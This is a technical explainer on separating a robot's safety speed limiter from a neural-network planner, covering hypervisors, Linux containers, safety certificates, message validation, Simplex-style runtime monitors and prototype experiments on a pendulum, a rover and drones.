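QNX built its hypervisor on an existing real-time operating system. According to QNX, the Hypervisor for Safety consists of QNX OS for Safety, virtualization extensions and a separate process for each virtual machine. QNX's *Protecting the hypervisor and its guests*, a guide to the older version 2.0, explains that these processes run outside the microkernel. If a bug or an attack corrupts the process that hosts Linux, the microkernel should keep working.

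The guide also describes a start-up check that prevents the virtual machines from starting if the configuration gives one device to two owners. If an engineer assigned the LiDAR port to both partitions, this check would catch the mistake, whereas Jailhouse would accept it.

According to QNX's brief for version 8.0, builders can run safety software in its own virtual machine or directly on QNX, next to the virtual machine that contains Linux. Running the limiter directly on QNX removes one operating system from beneath it. But the limiter then shares QNX with any drivers that serve Linux, so builders have to make sure heavy demand from Linux doesn't delay it. QNX runs its drivers as separate processes, so a crash in one should not corrupt the limiter.

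QNX's *Design safe states* describes what the hypervisor should do when it detects a condition it cannot handle. If the condition affects only one virtual machine, the hypervisor terminates that machine and keeps running the others. Losing the planner's Linux this way only makes the robot stop, but if the hypervisor terminates the limiter's virtual machine, something else must stop the motors. If the condition isn't confined to a virtual machine, the whole hypervisor shuts down.

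That shutdown ends with a routine in the board support package, the code that adapts QNX to a particular board. The routine must put the entire system into a safe state, and typically restarts the chip. But a restart makes the example robot safe only if the motor controller stops the motors when it no longer receives commands. QNX cannot guarantee this because the robot's builders choose the motor controller.

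ACRN is an open-source hypervisor from another Linux Foundation project. In its partition mode, each virtual machine has its own cores, memory and devices, much as in Jailhouse. Unlike Jailhouse, ACRN starts before the operating systems, so the planner's Linux never has full control at start-up. Partition mode doesn't need the privileged Linux virtual machine that ACRN's usual mode relies on to share devices. The limiter depends on the hypervisor and the chip's start-up firmware.

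VOSYSmonitor, from the French company Virtual Open Systems, runs at the fourth privilege level and separates a real-time operating system in the secure world from Linux in the normal world. ELISA describes a hardware firewall on the memory bus that can enforce such a separation and that only secure software can configure. The firewall blocks a core in the normal world from memory reserved for the secure world, whatever Linux's address tables contain.

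The protection works in one direction, because secure software can also access normal memory. This suits the speed limiter, which needs protection from the planner more than the reverse. However, the monitor has the highest privilege on the chip, so no other software can contain a fault in it.

### Containers on one Linux kernel

Red Hat In-Vehicle OS is a Linux distribution for cars that runs safety software and ordinary software on one kernel. CentOS's *Mixed criticality concepts and design* explains how it separates them. Ordinary programs run in containers inside a "QM partition", which has its own directory tree and its own program for starting and stopping services. Kernel namespaces restrict which processes and files these programs can see, and control groups (cgroups) limit their processor time and memory. SELinux attaches a label to every process and file, and the kernel checks each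 action against rules for those labels.

Under these rules, safety programs can monitor and stop programs in the QM partition, but programs there cannot see or stop anything outside it. When memory runs short, the kernel can terminate ordinary programs and, as a last resort, the entire QM partition. This order is right for the example robot because the limiter can still stop the robot after the planner is terminated.

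Red Hat's *Pioneering efficient automotive mixed-criticality software design* describes a demonstration with the toolmaker Vector on a Qualcomm car chip. A sensor program, standing in for a driver-assistance function, ran alongside a program that puts the system under load. When the team configured the load program as safety software, it slowed the sensor program. When they moved it to the QM partition, the sensor program ran normally.

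The demonstration shows that the limits work against that load. It is weak evidence that they would work against a neural network or a hostile program, because cgroups limit processor time and the amount of memory a program occupies, but not how often it accesses that memory. Those accesses can make the limiter late.

### Routes through the kernel

Container boundaries restrict programs, but the kernel has no comparable internal boundaries. ELISA explains that all cores share one set of address tables for kernel code, so any part of the kernel can write to any other part that those tables mark as writable. The tables also map almost all the memory Linux manages, normally including the pages of ordinary programs.

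Suppose the limiter runs under the same Linux as the planner and stores its stopping distance in a page of memory. The next page down belongs to the Wi-Fi driver, and a bug makes the driver write just past the end of its buffer, changing the stopping distance. The MMU raises no fault because the driver runs in the kernel, which has permission to write there. Marking the page read-only in the limiter's own page table would not help, because the kernel's map can give the same page different permissions.

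ELISA describes several other ways in which faults can spread:

- **Address tables.** These are also in memory that the kernel can write to. Linux protects itself mainly through these tables, so the same fault that requires protection may damage it.
- **Memory management.** Unless builders configure it otherwise, Linux can remove a program's pages from memory when space runs short and load them again later. It can also kill a program to free memory. A limiter could stall or disappear because the planner needed more space.
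- **DMA.** With a single kernel, the planner's drivers and the limiter depend on the same software to configure the hardware that should block a device's stray writes.
- **The isolation features themselves.** When an ordinary program opens files or starts threads very often, it makes the kernel run the large and complicated code of SELinux and cgroups just as often. By default, nobody has qualified this code for safety, and a bug in it can corrupt the rest of the kernel.

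The last point applies to containers. Red Hat uses SELinux and cgroups to isolate safety programs from ordinary ones, and ELISA agrees that these mechanisms may be the less bad option. But the more severely a planner malfunctions, the more often the kernel runs the code meant to contain it.

### The case for and against Linux

The main argument for a single Linux is that it saves resources and work. The robot needs only one operating system, safety programs can use its existing drivers, and engineers update only one system. Red Hat adds that virtual machines make a system more complex to manage. ELISA points out that a hypervisor has faults of its own, so replacing containers with virtual machines doesn't remove every source of interference.

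ELISA is sceptical of arguments from past use, such as the argument that Linux can be trusted because a huge number of machines run it. To see its objection, suppose a robot's driver writes past the end of a buffer every few hours, but the neighbouring bytes are only padding, so the robot passes a year of tests. Then an engineer adds a camera driver, the compiler arranges memory differently, and the first driver now overwrites the limiter's stopping distance. The earlier tests showed only that nobody had triggered a visible error in the old arrangement.

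A safety argument based on past use requires evidence that the new system resembles the old ones in timing, memory layout, build settings and workload. A robot's workload keeps changing if its planner is updated often. Freezing the kernel would help at first, but the builders would have to adapt every important security fix to the old version, and that work would grow each year.

ELISA distinguishes two ways to justify a safety measure. Engineers can block a type of interference with something independent of its source, or they can identify every possible source and deal with each one. The first method works even if some sources are unknown. A hypervisor that blocks writes from Linux uses this method, since it blocks them whichever driver contains the bug. Relying on the kernel's own controls is much closer to the second method, and the kernel is too large for anyone to be confident that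 they have found every source.

For the example robot, a hypervisor is the safer choice if the limiter is the only barrier between the planner and the motors. The planner's large GPU driver runs in the kernel, so in the single-kernel design a bug in it could corrupt the limiter. Linux is easier to justify when the safety function needs only a moderate grade and an external device can detect its failure. ELISA suggests pairing a self-test with a watchdog, so that a corrupted self-test fails to reset the watchdog. This detects some interference without relying on Linux to repair itself.

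Red Hat's system can also be used with a hypervisor. CentOS shows version 1.0 inside one virtual machine, next to another that contains an ASIL D operating system. In a vehicle set up this way, Linux separates ASIL B software from ordinary software, and the hypervisor separates both from the most critical functions.

### What a certificate asserts

The safety certificates for these products concern systematic faults, which are defects of design, code or configuration that recur under the same conditions. Random hardware faults, which are physical failures at unpredictable times, need a separate assessment of the chip. Assessors can't count the defects that remain in a kernel, so they judge whether its developers specified, wrote, reviewed and tested it as rigorously as the standard requires. An ASIL D certificate for a hypervisor therefore doesn't measure how often one partition disturbs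 another.

TÜV Rheinland's one-page *Certificate* (2015) for QNX OS for Safety leaves much to other documents. It expired in 2020, so it is useful only as an example. It gives the operating system a systematic capability of 3 under IEC 61508, which means that its protection against systematic faults is good enough for safety functions up to SIL 3, provided builders follow the safety manual.

It also classifies the operating system as a "safety element out of context", meaning that QNX developed it without a particular vehicle in mind and had to assume what builders would need and how they would use it. The safety manual lists these assumptions of use as conditions, and the certificate requires builders to observe them. An assessor who approves the operating system has not examined the robot, its motors or its limiter.

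The certificate applies only to products identical to the one TÜV Rheinland tested, and a separate list gives the approved versions. It would not cover a kernel that a robot builder had patched. It also becomes invalid when the standards it is based on change. Its automotive part used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which ISO replaced in 2018, so read literally, that part lapsed before the printed expiry date. New editions of both standards are in preparation, so builders should check what their current certificates say about such changes.

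BSI's security certificates for PikeOS follow the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, at assurance level 5 out of 7 with some stricter requirements added. According to the 2023 report, PikeOS keeps partitions apart even when the applications in them are malicious. This goes further than a typical safety assessment, which considers mistakes and breakdowns more than deliberate attacks.

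But BSI's definition of separation in time is narrower than the robot needs. PikeOS enforces this separation by giving each partition a predefined amount of processor time on each core. A neighbouring partition that floods a memory bank with requests can slow the limiter without taking any of its processor time. SYSGO also advertises cache colouring and memory bandwidth monitoring to counter such interference, but the builders would need separate evidence that these additional measures work on their chip.

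### Current certificates

The table shows the products' published grades. The information comes from BSI, SYSGO, QNX and Red Hat.

| Product | Standard and grade | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| PikeOS 5.1.3 | Common Criteria level 5, with additions | Microkernel and system software |
| PikeOS 5.1.3 on two NXP chips | Common Criteria level 5, with additions | Also the platform support package and certain drivers |
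| PikeOS 5.1.3 | IEC 61508 SIL 3; ISO 26262 ASIL D | For ISO 26262, Part 6 on software |
| QNX Hypervisor for Safety 8.0 | IEC 61508 SIL 3; ISO 26262 ASIL D; IEC 62304 Class C (medical software) | Hypervisor as a component for builders to integrate |
| Red Hat In-Vehicle OS | ISO 26262, up to ASIL B | Selected requirements of Parts 3 and 6 |

SYSGO says TÜV SÜD certified PikeOS for safety. The general security certificate is valid until 19 September 2027, according to BSI's *PikeOS Separation Kernel, Version 5.1.3* (2022). The security certificate for the NXP chips is valid until 17 September 2028. BSI limits the validity period because attack methods improve. For users who need up-to-date results, it recommends more frequent reassessment, for example every year.

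QNX released version 8.0 of its safety hypervisor on 10 March 2026. The press release (QNX, 2026) describes it as "engineered to meet" SIL 4, but the product brief from the same month and the company's list of certificates give SIL 3. According to SYSGO, SIL 3 is the highest level for software alone under IEC 61508, and SIL 4 is possible only in combination with hardware. The example robot's builders should therefore plan on SIL 3.

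Builders also have to buy the right product, because the ordinary QNX Hypervisor and the safety product have almost the same name and version number. In the release notes for the ordinary version, QNX (2026) warns that the product has no safety certification and that nobody may use it in a safety-related production system. For the safety product, QNX mentions certified virtualization extensions and "supported virtual devices", so builders should check that each virtual device they use is on the supported list.

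QNX lists its safety hypervisor only as "certifiable" to ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard, which means that QNX considers certification possible but builders still have to justify it. For ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, QNX lists a certificate for QNX OS for Safety but not for the hypervisor. A builder who needs evidence of protection against attacks can't assume that the operating system's certificate covers the virtual machine boundary.

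Red Hat's certificate has the narrowest scope, covering only selected requirements of Part 6 of ISO 26262 and of Part 3, which deals with the early safety concept. CentOS adds that builders must follow limits and do further work set out in the safety documents, which only customers receive. The certificate would not be enough if the example robot's limiter had to meet ASIL D.

### Conditions for the example robot

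Builders often can't read the assumptions of use until they have bought the product. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source software platform for vehicles, has begun a public list of those that apply to QNX. The first entry in its draft *Assumptions of Use* has a number, a grade and a reference to the QNX safety manual, but doesn't include the condition itself. Engineers with access to the manual can use the list to divide up the work, but outsiders can't tell from it what they would have to prove.

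BSI publishes the conditions for its security certificate, and they translate easily to the robot:

| Condition in BSI's 2022 report | Evidence the robot's builders need |
|---|---|
| Privileged programs follow the manuals and respect the configured separation | Reviews and tests of the board-specific code and every kernel driver |
| An IOMMU controls DMA from devices that partitions can use, or the builders switch it off | Proof that the SMMU confines the camera, network controller and GPU |
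| PikeOS alone controls the resources that it and its programs need | Proof that no other processor or firmware can change the limiter's memory or clocks |
| Hardware, firmware and start-up code work correctly, without undocumented side effects on security | Documentation and known-fault lists from the chip maker |
| The people who configure the system are qualified and trustworthy | Independent review of the configuration, including a check for overlapping memory |

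The robot's builders can prove the second and fifth conditions mostly by themselves. They can read the loaded address tables, make a test device write outside its region, and have a second engineer check the configuration. The first condition is harder to prove if the chip maker supplies drivers without source code.

The fourth condition is probably the hardest to meet on a chip for AI software. Such a chip contains many processors and a lot of closed firmware, and no test can show that it has no undocumented side effects. BSI also leaves the builders to judge the remaining risk from information leaks that the hardware makes possible. The builders depend on the chip maker for much of the evidence they need, and a certificate for PikeOS doesn't supply it.

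QNX's guides add conditions on behaviour after a fault. The version 2.0 guide requires a program that watches the servers (processes that provide services such as drivers) and acts if one stops responding. The builders must choose the action, which can range from doing nothing to restarting the system. Hardware watchdogs are outside the hypervisor's scope, so the builders must also supply the example robot's watchdog.

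All these conditions are easier to meet with few devices and a fixed configuration. If the builders add a camera after certification, they need to check its driver, DMA path and interrupts, even though the hypervisor hasn't changed. If they replace only the network's weights, the evidence about memory access should remain valid, because it doesn't depend on what the planner computes.

### Halos Core on IGX Thor

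In June 2026, NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which combines hardware and safety software for robots that work near people. The hardware is IGX Thor, an industrial computer module for AI. Its basic system software is Halos Core, which NVIDIA describes as the next generation of DriveOS, its operating system for vehicles. Halos Core is available to developers in two configurations, both in early access.

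The first configuration runs only Linux on the main processor cores. NVIDIA adds a protocol for safety messages, software that collects hardware error reports, and firmware for two small processors. One is a safety island, similar to those on Texas Instruments' chips, and the other is a safety microcontroller.

In this configuration, builders can run the limiter outside Linux. In NVIDIA's example application, which uses warehouse cameras to control robots and forklifts, the software that decides when to stop or slow a machine runs on the safety island. The example robot's limiter is small enough that its builders could run it there too. Linux would then run only the planner, and the chip's hardware would provide most of the separation. If the builders put the limiter on the main cores instead, it would share a kernel with the planner, and ELISA's objections would apply.

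The second configuration adds NVIDIA's own hypervisor, which runs Linux for AI in one virtual machine and QNX for safety functions in the other. According to NVIDIA, adding QNX allows stronger software partitioning for uses that need higher safety integrity. For the example robot, this is the natural choice if the limiter needs more processing power or memory than the safety island has.

QNX supplies the operating system inside the safety partition, but NVIDIA's hypervisor isolates that partition from the AI software. The certificate for the QNX Hypervisor for Safety therefore doesn't cover that isolation. A builder with an ASIL D limiter needs ASIL D evidence for both NVIDIA's hypervisor and the QNX operating system.

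### Certification of Halos

NVIDIA describes Halos Core as certified to automotive safety standards and refers to assessments by TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, but its announcement doesn't give a grade for Halos Core or name a certificate for the hypervisor. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* page calls Halos OS, the wider software package that includes Halos Core, "safety-certified". For IGX Thor, the page directs readers to third-party documents for the configuration and scope. It also calls the hardware "certifiable" in one place and "certified" in another. Builders can't base a safety argument on these descriptions.

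| Part of the system | Published status |
|---|---|
| QNX OS for Safety 8.0 | Certified by TÜV Rheinland for SIL 3 and ASIL D |
| Halos Core | Certified to automotive standards, according to NVIDIA, which gives no grade in its announcement |
| NVIDIA's hypervisor | Described as isolating virtual machines; no certificate named in the announcement |
| Forklift application for loading trailers | Safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland |
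| Agility's Digit robot | Inspection by NVIDIA's lab, to be followed by third-party certification |

QNX reports that TÜV Rheinland has certified its operating system. It also describes the operating system "along with NVIDIA IGX Thor" as pre-certified up to SIL 3 and ASIL D, but the FAQ on the same page attributes the certification evidence to QNX OS for Safety alone. The narrower claim is the safer basis for planning.

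NVIDIA's inspection lab adds a stage between certifying components and certifying the finished robot. A robot company asks the lab to check that it has integrated the Halos components correctly and met the requirements for safety, AI and cybersecurity. The lab compares the robot's design with parts of Halos that have already been assessed, then issues a report and an inspection certificate. The company takes these to an outside body such as TÜV SÜD or UL Solutions for final certification.

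The lab is accredited as an inspection body, but it belongs to the company that sells the platform. Its inspection can find integration mistakes early and reduce the outside assessor's work, but the outside assessor still has to make the decision. Companies can be members of the lab without having a certified robot, so its list of 43 members shows interest in the process rather than how many robots have completed it.

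Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, plans to use IGX Thor and Halos OS in its own system for detecting people. The lab is inspecting Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against standards that include IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. An outside body does the final certification afterwards. NVIDIA says Digit's onboard sensors, IGX and Halos Core help manage the space around the robot as it moves through a warehouse near people.

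NVIDIA's announcement doesn't say which of the two configurations Agility will use, so it is unclear whether a hypervisor will separate Digit's safety functions from its other software. A partition running a simple limiter may also not be enough for Digit, because recognising people may require a neural network in its safety function. Agility would then have to show that the network can detect people and that it is isolated from the rest of the robot's software.

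## Messages the AI partition is allowed to send

The third premise about the example robot is that the AI partition cannot mislead the speed limiter through messages it is allowed to send. Isolation doesn't help here, because the robot can move only if the planner can propose a speed and a turning rate. The hypervisor therefore has to let the planner write to some memory that the limiter must read.

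*Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) examined 39 ways to split popular applications into isolated compartments. The researchers' testing tool found 629 potential vulnerabilities at the boundaries between compartments, and these often weakened the isolation or removed its benefit entirely. A common cause was that code in one compartment used data from another without checking it properly.

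A message from the planner can be bad in four ways, and each needs its own defence:

| Kind of message | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | The speed field contains something that isn't a number | A fixed format, which the limiter copies and then checks |
| Late | The planner answers 300 milliseconds after it received the LiDAR distances | A time limit that the limiter measures with its own clock |
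| Missing | Linux has crashed, and its last proposal is still in memory | A counter that must change, followed by a stop or a backup controller |
| Well-formed but harmful | "2 metres per second", toward a wall | A comparison with the limiter's own sensor data |

### Malformed messages

Like the example robot, the rover that Nesti and colleagues built has a one-way buffer for each direction, so a faulty planner can corrupt its own proposals but not the LiDAR distances.

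The planner could change its buffer at any moment, so the limiter should copy each message once into private memory, then check and use only that copy. Suppose instead that the limiter reads the buffer twice, first to check the speed and then to send it to the motors. If the planner writes 0.5 metres per second before the first read and changes it to 3 before the second, the robot accelerates to 3 metres per second even though the check worked.

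The compiler can add a second read that is not in the source code. Xen Project's *paravirtualized drivers incautious about shared memory contents*, a security advisory from 2015, describes this problem in drivers that serve virtual machines on the Xen hypervisor. A virtual machine could change the shared data between the two reads and, in some configurations, crash the whole computer or give its administrator higher privileges. Beulich (2015), in *backends*, corrected the drivers to read the shared contents only once. The limiter's builders should therefore inspect the compiled program as well as the source code.

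The message should contain no memory addresses, lengths or positions in a list. If it has a length field and the limiter copies as many bytes as the field specifies, a false length can make the limiter overwrite its own data. The hypervisor won't block this, because the limiter is allowed to write to its own memory. Lefeuvre and colleagues found that the complexity of the data crossing a boundary matters more than the number of functions, and that a handful of data structures often cause most of an interface's vulnerabilities. For the example robot, a message needs only a counter, a checksum and two numbers.

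The limiter should also never wait for the planner. If both partitions used a lock to take turns with the buffer, the planner could crash while holding the lock and block the limiter forever. In both prototypes by Nesti and colleagues, the safety partition checks the buffer on its own schedule.

Even a simple speed field can contain a value that a limiter fails to catch. Computers store fractions in a format that includes a value called "not a number", which can result from dividing zero by zero. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false, so a limiter with the rule "if the speed is above 1.5, replace it with 1.5" would pass it on to the motor controller. The rule "accept the speed if it is between 0 and 1.5, otherwise stop" would reject it.

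### Late and missing messages

When Linux crashes, its last proposal stays in shared memory. The proposal is complete and in range, and its checksum is correct, so without a freshness check the limiter would accept the same 1 metre per second in every cycle.

The usual remedy is a counter that the planner increases with each proposal. The counter is part of AUTOSAR's message protection, which AUTOSAR considers adequate up to ASIL D and permits between virtual machines on one chip. The protection works only for messages that arrive at fairly regular intervals, and the receiver must check them regularly or it may miss losses and delays. The protection reports faults to the receiver, but the receiver's designers must decide how it responds.

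These measures protect against faults between sender and receiver, so they do little against a hostile sender. Software that controls the AI partition can calculate a correct checksum for any speed it proposes. A literature review of vehicle software, *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025), also lists signed messages as a way to protect data. On the example robot, a signature would prove only that the proposal came from the AI partition, which the one-way buffer already ensures.

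The limiter should use its own clock to measure how long ago the counter last changed. If it relied on the planner's timestamps, a wrong clock in Linux could make old proposals look new. If the limiter accepts a proposal for up to 200 milliseconds, the robot can drive 20 centimetres on an outdated plan at 1 metre per second. This is tolerable as long as the limiter checks the proposal against the latest LiDAR distances in every cycle.

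### Range checks and envelope checks

The limiter only has to check whether the robot could still stop safely after carrying out a proposal. It can rarely determine whether the proposal is a good one.

Suppose the robot has a top speed of 3 metres per second, brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and travels for 0.2 seconds before the brakes take effect. At speed *v*, it needs 0.2*v* + *v*²/6 metres to stop. If a wall is 1 metre away and the planner proposes 3 metres per second, a range check that allows any speed up to the maximum accepts it. The robot would need 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1 metres to stop. An envelope check compares the stopping distance with the LiDAR distance and allows up to about 1.9 metres per second, which needs 0.38 + 0.60 = 0.98 metres.

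A series of proposals can be harmful even if each one passes this check. A planner that alternates between proposing full speed and zero might make the robot drop its load or tip over. The limiter must therefore also limit acceleration, which requires it to store the last command it issued.

The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to machines for which slowing down isn't enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. Engineers can justify such a system by thoroughly verifying the backup controller, the boundary at which it takes over and the switching logic. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate during operation where the backup controller would take the machine. It keeps the most recent safe path,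 so the machine can always fall back on it.

The monitor can receive the same harmful commands whether it is isolated by hardware or by virtualization. In *S3A* (2012), the monitor and backup controller run on a separate programmable chip to protect the machine from malware in the main controller. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* instead uses virtualization to separate two control environments.

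### A pendulum under the CLARE hypervisor

Nesti and colleagues first tested their design on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely at the arm's end. They used an AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip with a type-1 hypervisor called CLARE. One virtual machine ran Linux and the neural network on three cores. The other ran a real-time operating system, Erika3, on the fourth core and controlled the sensors and motor, so Linux could affect the pendulum only by sending messages to that virtual machine.

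In each 4-millisecond cycle, the safety partition measured the pendulum's state and wrote it to a buffer that holds a single sample. The state consists of the angles and angular speeds of the pole and the arm. The network read the state and wrote a motor command to a second buffer. The network had 769 parameters and was trained in simulation.

The backup controller, which ran in the safety partition, used a simple formula that multiplies each deviation from the upright position by a fixed number. It can recover the pole from a small lean but not from a large one. The states from which it succeeds form its region of attraction. The exact shape of this region is unknown, so the team fitted an ellipsoid that should lie inside it. A state *x* is inside the ellipsoid if

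*x'Px* < 1,

where *P* is a fixed table of 4 × 4 numbers and *x'* is the state written as a row. The product is a single number that is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid.

A simplified pendulum with invented numbers shows how the test works. Let *a* be the pole's lean in degrees and *b* its speed in degrees per second, and let

*x'Px* = *a*²/100 + *ab*/500 + *b*²/2,500.

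If the pole leans 6 degrees and is falling further at 40 degrees per second, the result is 0.36 + 0.48 + 0.64 = 1.48, and the monitor switches to the backup controller. If it leans just as far but is swinging back at the same speed, the result is 0.36 − 0.48 + 0.64 = 0.52, and the network stays in control.

The real monitor ran this test every 2 milliseconds. It returned control to the network only after the result fell below 0.1, because a single threshold could have made it switch back and forth constantly. When the team gave the pole a strong push, the network drove the pendulum toward instability. The monitor switched to the backup controller, which brought the pole close to upright, and the network then resumed control.

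This test considers only the pendulum's state and ignores the motor command. The team can therefore replace the network without changing the test, but a bad command can take effect before the monitor responds. In the simplified example, a pole that leans 6 degrees and falls at 27 degrees per second gives a result of 0.98, so the network is still in control. If one full-power command then adds 8 degrees per second within 4 milliseconds, the result rises to about 1.29, and the backup controller takes over in a state from which nobody has shown it can recover.

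The team acknowledges this gap. A stricter monitor would predict the next state and reject any command that led outside the ellipsoid. The team left this check out because time and computing resources were limited, the ellipsoid was conservative, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. But those experiments used a network trained to balance the pole, so they provide little evidence of how the monitor would handle software that sends the worst possible command at the worst moment. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a mobile robot design in which the monitor checks the proposed actions as well as the state.

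The team checked the ellipsoid by running simulations from states on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The backup controller did not fail in any of them, but the team cautions that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

A cautious ellipsoid also makes the monitor take control from the network in many states that are actually safe. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers. The robot works out its safe region while it drives and switches between these controllers, so the learned controller can operate in more states. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

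The monitor took less than 7 microseconds to read the network's command, calculate *x'Px* and choose a controller, even when the longest times for each step are added together. A full exchange, including the network's calculation, took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds in 10,000 runs, within the control period of 4,000 microseconds.

The margin is only 24 microseconds, and 10,000 cycles cover only 40 seconds of operation, so a longer run might well exceed the period. A late answer should not make the pole fall, because the monitor also checks whether the network's command is fresh, and the backup controller doesn't need Linux. If answers were late, the backup controller would control the pendulum more often.

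### A rover with three speed zones

The second prototype was a wheeled rover that drove about 20 metres through a corridor with two bends. The dangers there were walls and obstacles, so the team used distances instead of a stability formula, which would have been of little use. The safety partition received the LiDAR scans through its own network port, discarded points higher than the rover and reduced the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side. It passed these to the neural network, which proposed a speed and a turning rate.

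The monitor then applied its three zones, limiting the rover's speed in the outer two and stopping it in the innermost. Outside all three, the network's command went to the motors unchanged.

The innermost zone can be small because the rover slows in stages. The example robot needs 1.5 metres to stop from 3 metres per second, but only 17 centimetres from 1 metre per second. A single stop zone for full speed would be nearly as long as the corridor was wide.

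The team set the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. To test the front zones, they sent the rover toward a wall with a constant speed command close to its maximum of about 3 metres per second, and the zones slowed it in time. This is a better test of harmful messages than the simulated attack, because full speed toward a wall is about the worst speed command a planner can send. The team kept the side zones smaller, so the result doesn't apply to them.

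Messages between the partitions took microseconds, and in 3,000 runs the rover's main safety program always finished within its 100-millisecond period, even with the wait for the network's output. The LiDAR determined the reaction time, because it delivered only about ten scans per second.

The simulated attack doubled the network's speed output through an ordinary ROS 2 topic, a named channel on which programs publish values. The team had given the network's program a topic for setting a speed multiplier. The faster commands reached the safety partition through the permitted buffer, so the attack tested the monitor's speed limits, not the hypervisor's isolation.

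The attack was mild even as a test of the monitor, because the network still steered to avoid the walls, though it weaved more at the higher speed. A hostile planner could steer into a wall on purpose, and Nesti and colleagues describe limits on the rover's speed but none on its turning rate. A tougher test would include sharp turns close to walls, repeated old messages and values that aren't numbers.

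### Valid commands that endanger drones

The rover's planner can send only two numbers, but many machines accept far more. Drones often receive commands through MAVLink, a protocol that defines more than 300 commands. An earlier US military research programme isolated a drone's network software with seL4, a separation kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, so that bugs in that software couldn't affect the flight controls. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, point out that this isolation doesn't protect a drone from valid commands with harmful effects.

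They studied three kinds of such commands:

- **Unsafe combinations of settings.** An operator can change the drone's control settings in flight. A value can be within its permitted range and still make the drone unstable because of the values of other settings.
- **Commands at the wrong time.** One autopilot's manual says the drone should not open its parachute while it is climbing, but the software doesn't enforce this.
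- **Inconsistent sequences.** The ground station announces how many waypoints a route has and then sends them. If the numbers differ, the drone may later mix old waypoints into a new route. This happened to a pilot by accident, so it doesn't take an attacker.

The defence combines isolation with a checking program called DATUM. seL4 keeps the network software and the autopilot in separate virtual machines. The network software writes each decoded command to shared memory. DATUM checks the command against rules about the other settings, the drone's current state and the expected order of messages, and forwards it only if it passes. Without the isolation, an attacker who had taken over the network software could bypass DATUM and send commands straight to the autopilot.

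The team tested the design in simulation with two widely used autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. DATUM detected all three kinds of attack. The table shows the average message delay and the memory use:

| Autopilot | Set-up | Delay (milliseconds) | Memory (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot | Linux only | 3.4 | 39 |
| ArduPilot | With isolation | 3.8 | 71 |
| ArduPilot | With isolation and DATUM | 4.1 | 85 |
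| PX4 | Linux only | 1.0 | 90 |
| PX4 | With isolation | 6.7 | 121 |
| PX4 | With isolation and DATUM | 6.9 | 135 |

The checks themselves added about 0.25 milliseconds in both cases, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements. PX4's larger increase came from the isolated set-up. The team attributes most of the overhead to the way the two virtual machines exchange data, and expects a more careful implementation to reduce it.

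The team had written rules for exactly these three attacks, so the detection result shows only that DATUM can enforce a rule once someone has thought of it. With more than 300 commands, and 200 adjustable settings in PX4 alone, nobody can be sure the list of rules is complete.

Writing a correct rule is also hard. The paper's example formula limits how fast the drone may pitch to the product of three other settings. One of them is zero by default, so the formula would then forbid any pitching. It also permits faster pitching as the other settings rise, although the crash the paper describes occurred when two of them were high.

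Rules can also block useful commands. For example, a rule against opening the parachute during a climb would stop a skilled pilot who might do so to avoid a head-on collision.

The example robot avoids most of these problems because its planner can send only a proposed speed and turning rate. Its builders should keep this limit. If they later let the planner change the braking settings or upload routes to the safety partition, each new type of message will need its own rules.

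### Blind spots

A monitor can check only for the dangers that its sensors and rules cover. The example robot's LiDAR may not detect a glass door, and if it scans horizontally, it won't detect a staircase going down. If the LiDAR misses either hazard, a proposal to drive toward it at 1 metre per second would pass every check in the limiter, because the measured distances would be large.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* warns that a natural and widely used way of certifying such systems breaks the separation between the checking component and the planner, which weakens the argument that builders can replace the planner freely. Builders could easily lose that separation in testing. If they drive the robot past 10,000 obstacles with a planner that happens to keep to the main aisles, the limiter might miss only one. A new planner might then take a shortcut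 through an area with glass doors, where the limiter misses one obstacle in 100. The limiter hasn't changed, but its measured failure rate depended on where the old planner drove.

The builders can avoid this by testing the limiter against each type of obstacle separately, regardless of how the planner usually behaves. For dangers the LiDAR can't detect, they need another sensor, a physical barrier, or a way to keep the robot out of the area without relying on the planner.

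### Data the limiter can use and devices it must own

The AI partition often has information that would help the limiter, such as a camera network's report that a person is standing behind a pallet. The limiter can use such a report safely if it can only lower the speed limit. It calculates one limit from its own LiDAR and another from the report, and applies the smaller:

allowed speed = min(limit from LiDAR, limit from report).

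The result never exceeds the LiDAR limit, whatever the camera network reports. A report that the path is clear must not raise that limit, because the limiter cannot verify the report.

Information can flow more freely in the other direction, since giving the planner more information can't weaken the limiter. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), an earlier design called Neural Simplex sends some information from the safe controller to the complex one to reduce unnecessary interventions. *Synergistic Simplex* goes further and lets the machine-learning and safety layers cooperate in perception. The builders of any such design have to show that a wrong result from the machine-learning layer can't cancel the safety layer's own detection of an obstacle.

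For the example robot, these principles lead to the following rules:

| Data from the AI partition | What the limiter should do |
|---|---|
| Proposed speed and turning rate | Accept them after a check against its own LiDAR distances |
| "Person ahead" | Lower the speed limit |
| "Path clear" | Ignore it |
| The robot's current speed | Use its own wheel sensors instead |
| The current time | Use its own clock instead |
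| "Docking, use smaller zones" | Accept it only if its own sensor detects the dock |
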